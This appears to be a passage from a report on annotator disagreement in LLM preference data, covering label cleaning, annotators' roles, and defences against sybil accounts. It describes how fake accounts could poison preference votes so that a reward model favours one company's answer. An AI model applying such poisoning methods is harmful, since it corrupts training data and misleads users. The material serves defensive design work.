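Close divisions are common on questions of value. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to use five-point scales to rate answers to questions about gender. At least two people rated each answer, and their ratings differed 85% of the time, counting even a four and a five as different.

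Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal, so a developer can't confidently predict a person's opinion from their group.

Keeping the disagreement didn't make the trained models less safe. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, because a majority vote reduces several ratings of an answer to one.

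Tools for finding wrong labels can easily flag such disagreement as error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran one on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and it flagged 39% of the human labels as possibly wrong. Yeh and Li define cleaning as removing or correcting pairs that are poor in quality or have an unreliable label, such as one favouring the worse answer. That makes sense for a mistaken medical fact, but the care-home question may have no worse answer, and the definition has no category for a good pair on which sensible people disagree.

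Repeating questions can separate some sincere opinions from careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same exchange, and classed 25 as answers with no real opinion behind them. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight, rewriting questions that confuse people, and keeping stable opinions even when they are unpopular.

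This protects the 100 people who chose B if they answer consistently, but it also protects consistent liars. A consistency filter can also change the values a model learns. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did, so keeping only consistent people would make the resulting model stricter.

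### When a developer may overrule annotators

Whether deleting a sincere label is wrong depends on why the developer asked for it. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. InstructGPT fits this description, since its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. If an annotator disagrees with the designers under this model, the designers have no reason to keep the annotator's label.

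In the evidence model, annotators help the designers learn facts, such as the correct dose of a drug, or learn what a community thinks, such as whether people find a lyric offensive. Expertise matters for questions of fact, so several neurologists can reasonably outweigh 121 anonymous votes about a migraine herb. When the question is what a community thinks, the spread of answers is the finding, and a developer who deletes outliers falsifies it.

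In the authority model, annotators have some right to decide, and the developer should follow their decision without first agreeing that it is correct. Coyne doesn't think anyone gains this right merely by working as an annotator. The annotators have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by them.

The table uses Coyne's examples of each role. The right-hand column extends the argument to anchors.

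| Question | Annotators' role | When an anchor may overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers' judgment | Whenever it reflects the designers' wishes better |
| Is this drug dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | When it is better evidence |
| Is this language offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | When the labels misrepresent the community |
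| Should the model take a position on a political controversy? | Authority | Not for disagreement alone |

If annotators have authority, it comes from who they are, so a developer can still remove sybils. A hundred accounts controlled by one person are not a hundred representatives of the public, however they vote. Identity checks and random selection suit these questions better than an anchor because they exclude people for being fake or unrepresentative, not for their opinions. By the same reasoning, users who choose when to click thumbs-up have little claim to authority, since nobody selected them to represent anyone.

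A developer that mixes the roles might say that the public shaped its model's political answers while removing every annotator who disagreed with its staff. Coyne warns that this lets developers appear to share responsibility for a model's behaviour while keeping control of it. The recommended solution is a separate process for each kind of question, with its own annotators, instructions and checks. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide what to do when, for example, an accurate answer is also offensive.

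The care-home question could fall under more than one role. A company might reasonably claim the right to decide how its product gives personal advice. But if hundreds of millions of people rely on that advice, it is harder to justify letting a few designers decide what children owe their parents, and harder still to justify leaving the answer to whatever a base model absorbed in pretraining.

### Who gets the minority's share

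Leaving out the anchor doesn't guarantee the minority a fair hearing either, because anyone who opens enough accounts can take some of its share. Suppose the developer wants the model to reflect opinion in proportion, so that it gives answer B 10% of the time. A company then opens 1,000 accounts that all vote for answer C, which recommends the company's care homes. C now has half of the 2,000 votes, and B's share falls from 10% to 5%.

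Proportional systems are also easier to exploit on a small scale. If the model always gave the most popular answer, 100 fake accounts voting for C would not change its answer when A had 900 votes. Under proportional representation, the same accounts would win C about 9% of the model's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly warn that combining people's different preferences invites strategic and malicious labelling.

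Some methods go further and give priority to whichever group the model has served worst so far. An attacker could invent a group with extreme preferences that the model never satisfies, so the group would keep its priority. Verifying that a small group's members exist therefore becomes more important when a system does more for such groups.

### Alternatives to deletion

When a label conflicts with the anchor, a developer can review it instead of deleting it. In the care-home example, a reviewer could ask some of the 100 dissenters to explain their choice, or compare their votes with their answers to other questions about family. The tool that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF marked about 125,000 labels, and reviewing them all at two minutes each would take one person about two years of full-time work. Reviewers would probably have to work from samples, and they need instructions not to reject an answer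 merely because they disagree with it.

Checking where the labels came from is often more informative than checking what they favour. Sincere dissenters will usually have joined at different times, use different devices and disagree with one another about most other things, whereas sybils may have arrived in the same week and voted the same way on everything. Anchors would then be used to identify the disputed subject, and evidence about the accounts to decide which votes count.

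This can also go wrong, because a real minority sometimes looks like a coordinated campaign. Members of a religious community might all join after someone recommends the work at a meeting, share an internet connection and hold similar views on family duty. A developer should therefore look for evidence that one person controls several accounts, which is a stronger reason to exclude them than similar votes or a shared address. Looking for this evidence still won't catch an attacker who pays 100 real people to vote.

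Using several anchors with different leanings can protect some dissenting labels. A developer could combine reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen with a small panel of people, and act against a label only when all of them reject it. When the anchors disagree, the question may be one of values, and the developer could let the annotators' votes stand. This leaves more room for attackers, who need only one anchor to accept their labels. It also doesn't help against leanings that all the anchors share, such as those the three judges in *PoliticsBench* seem to have shared.

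Finally, the developer can stop looking for a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, discusses whether to aim for an average, a reward for each subgroup, a personal reward for each user or a robust combination. Fang and colleagues' reward model instead records disagreement as a spread around the average score. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, models trained on different groups' ratings differed by 3 to 5 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness.

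Training a separate reward model for each group makes each group easier to attack but limits the damage. If the 100 people who chose B have their own reward model, 101 fake members can reverse its preference, whereas an attacker needed 801 fake accounts to reverse the majority's preference in the combined vote. The attack on the small group would affect only the users who receive that group's model. If each user had a personal reward model, fake accounts could distort only the answers they receive themselves, but most users give too little feedback to train a reward model on it alone.

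A developer can also decide in advance which groups vote on a question and what share of the vote each group gets, using a method Coyne describes called jury learning. If the group that favours caring for parents at home always has 10% of the seats, 1,000 new accounts can't change that share, whichever group they join. Accounts that join this group could still outvote its real members for control of its seats, so the developer would have to check who belongs to it. The choice of groups and proportions also affects the model's values as much as the choice of an anchor does.
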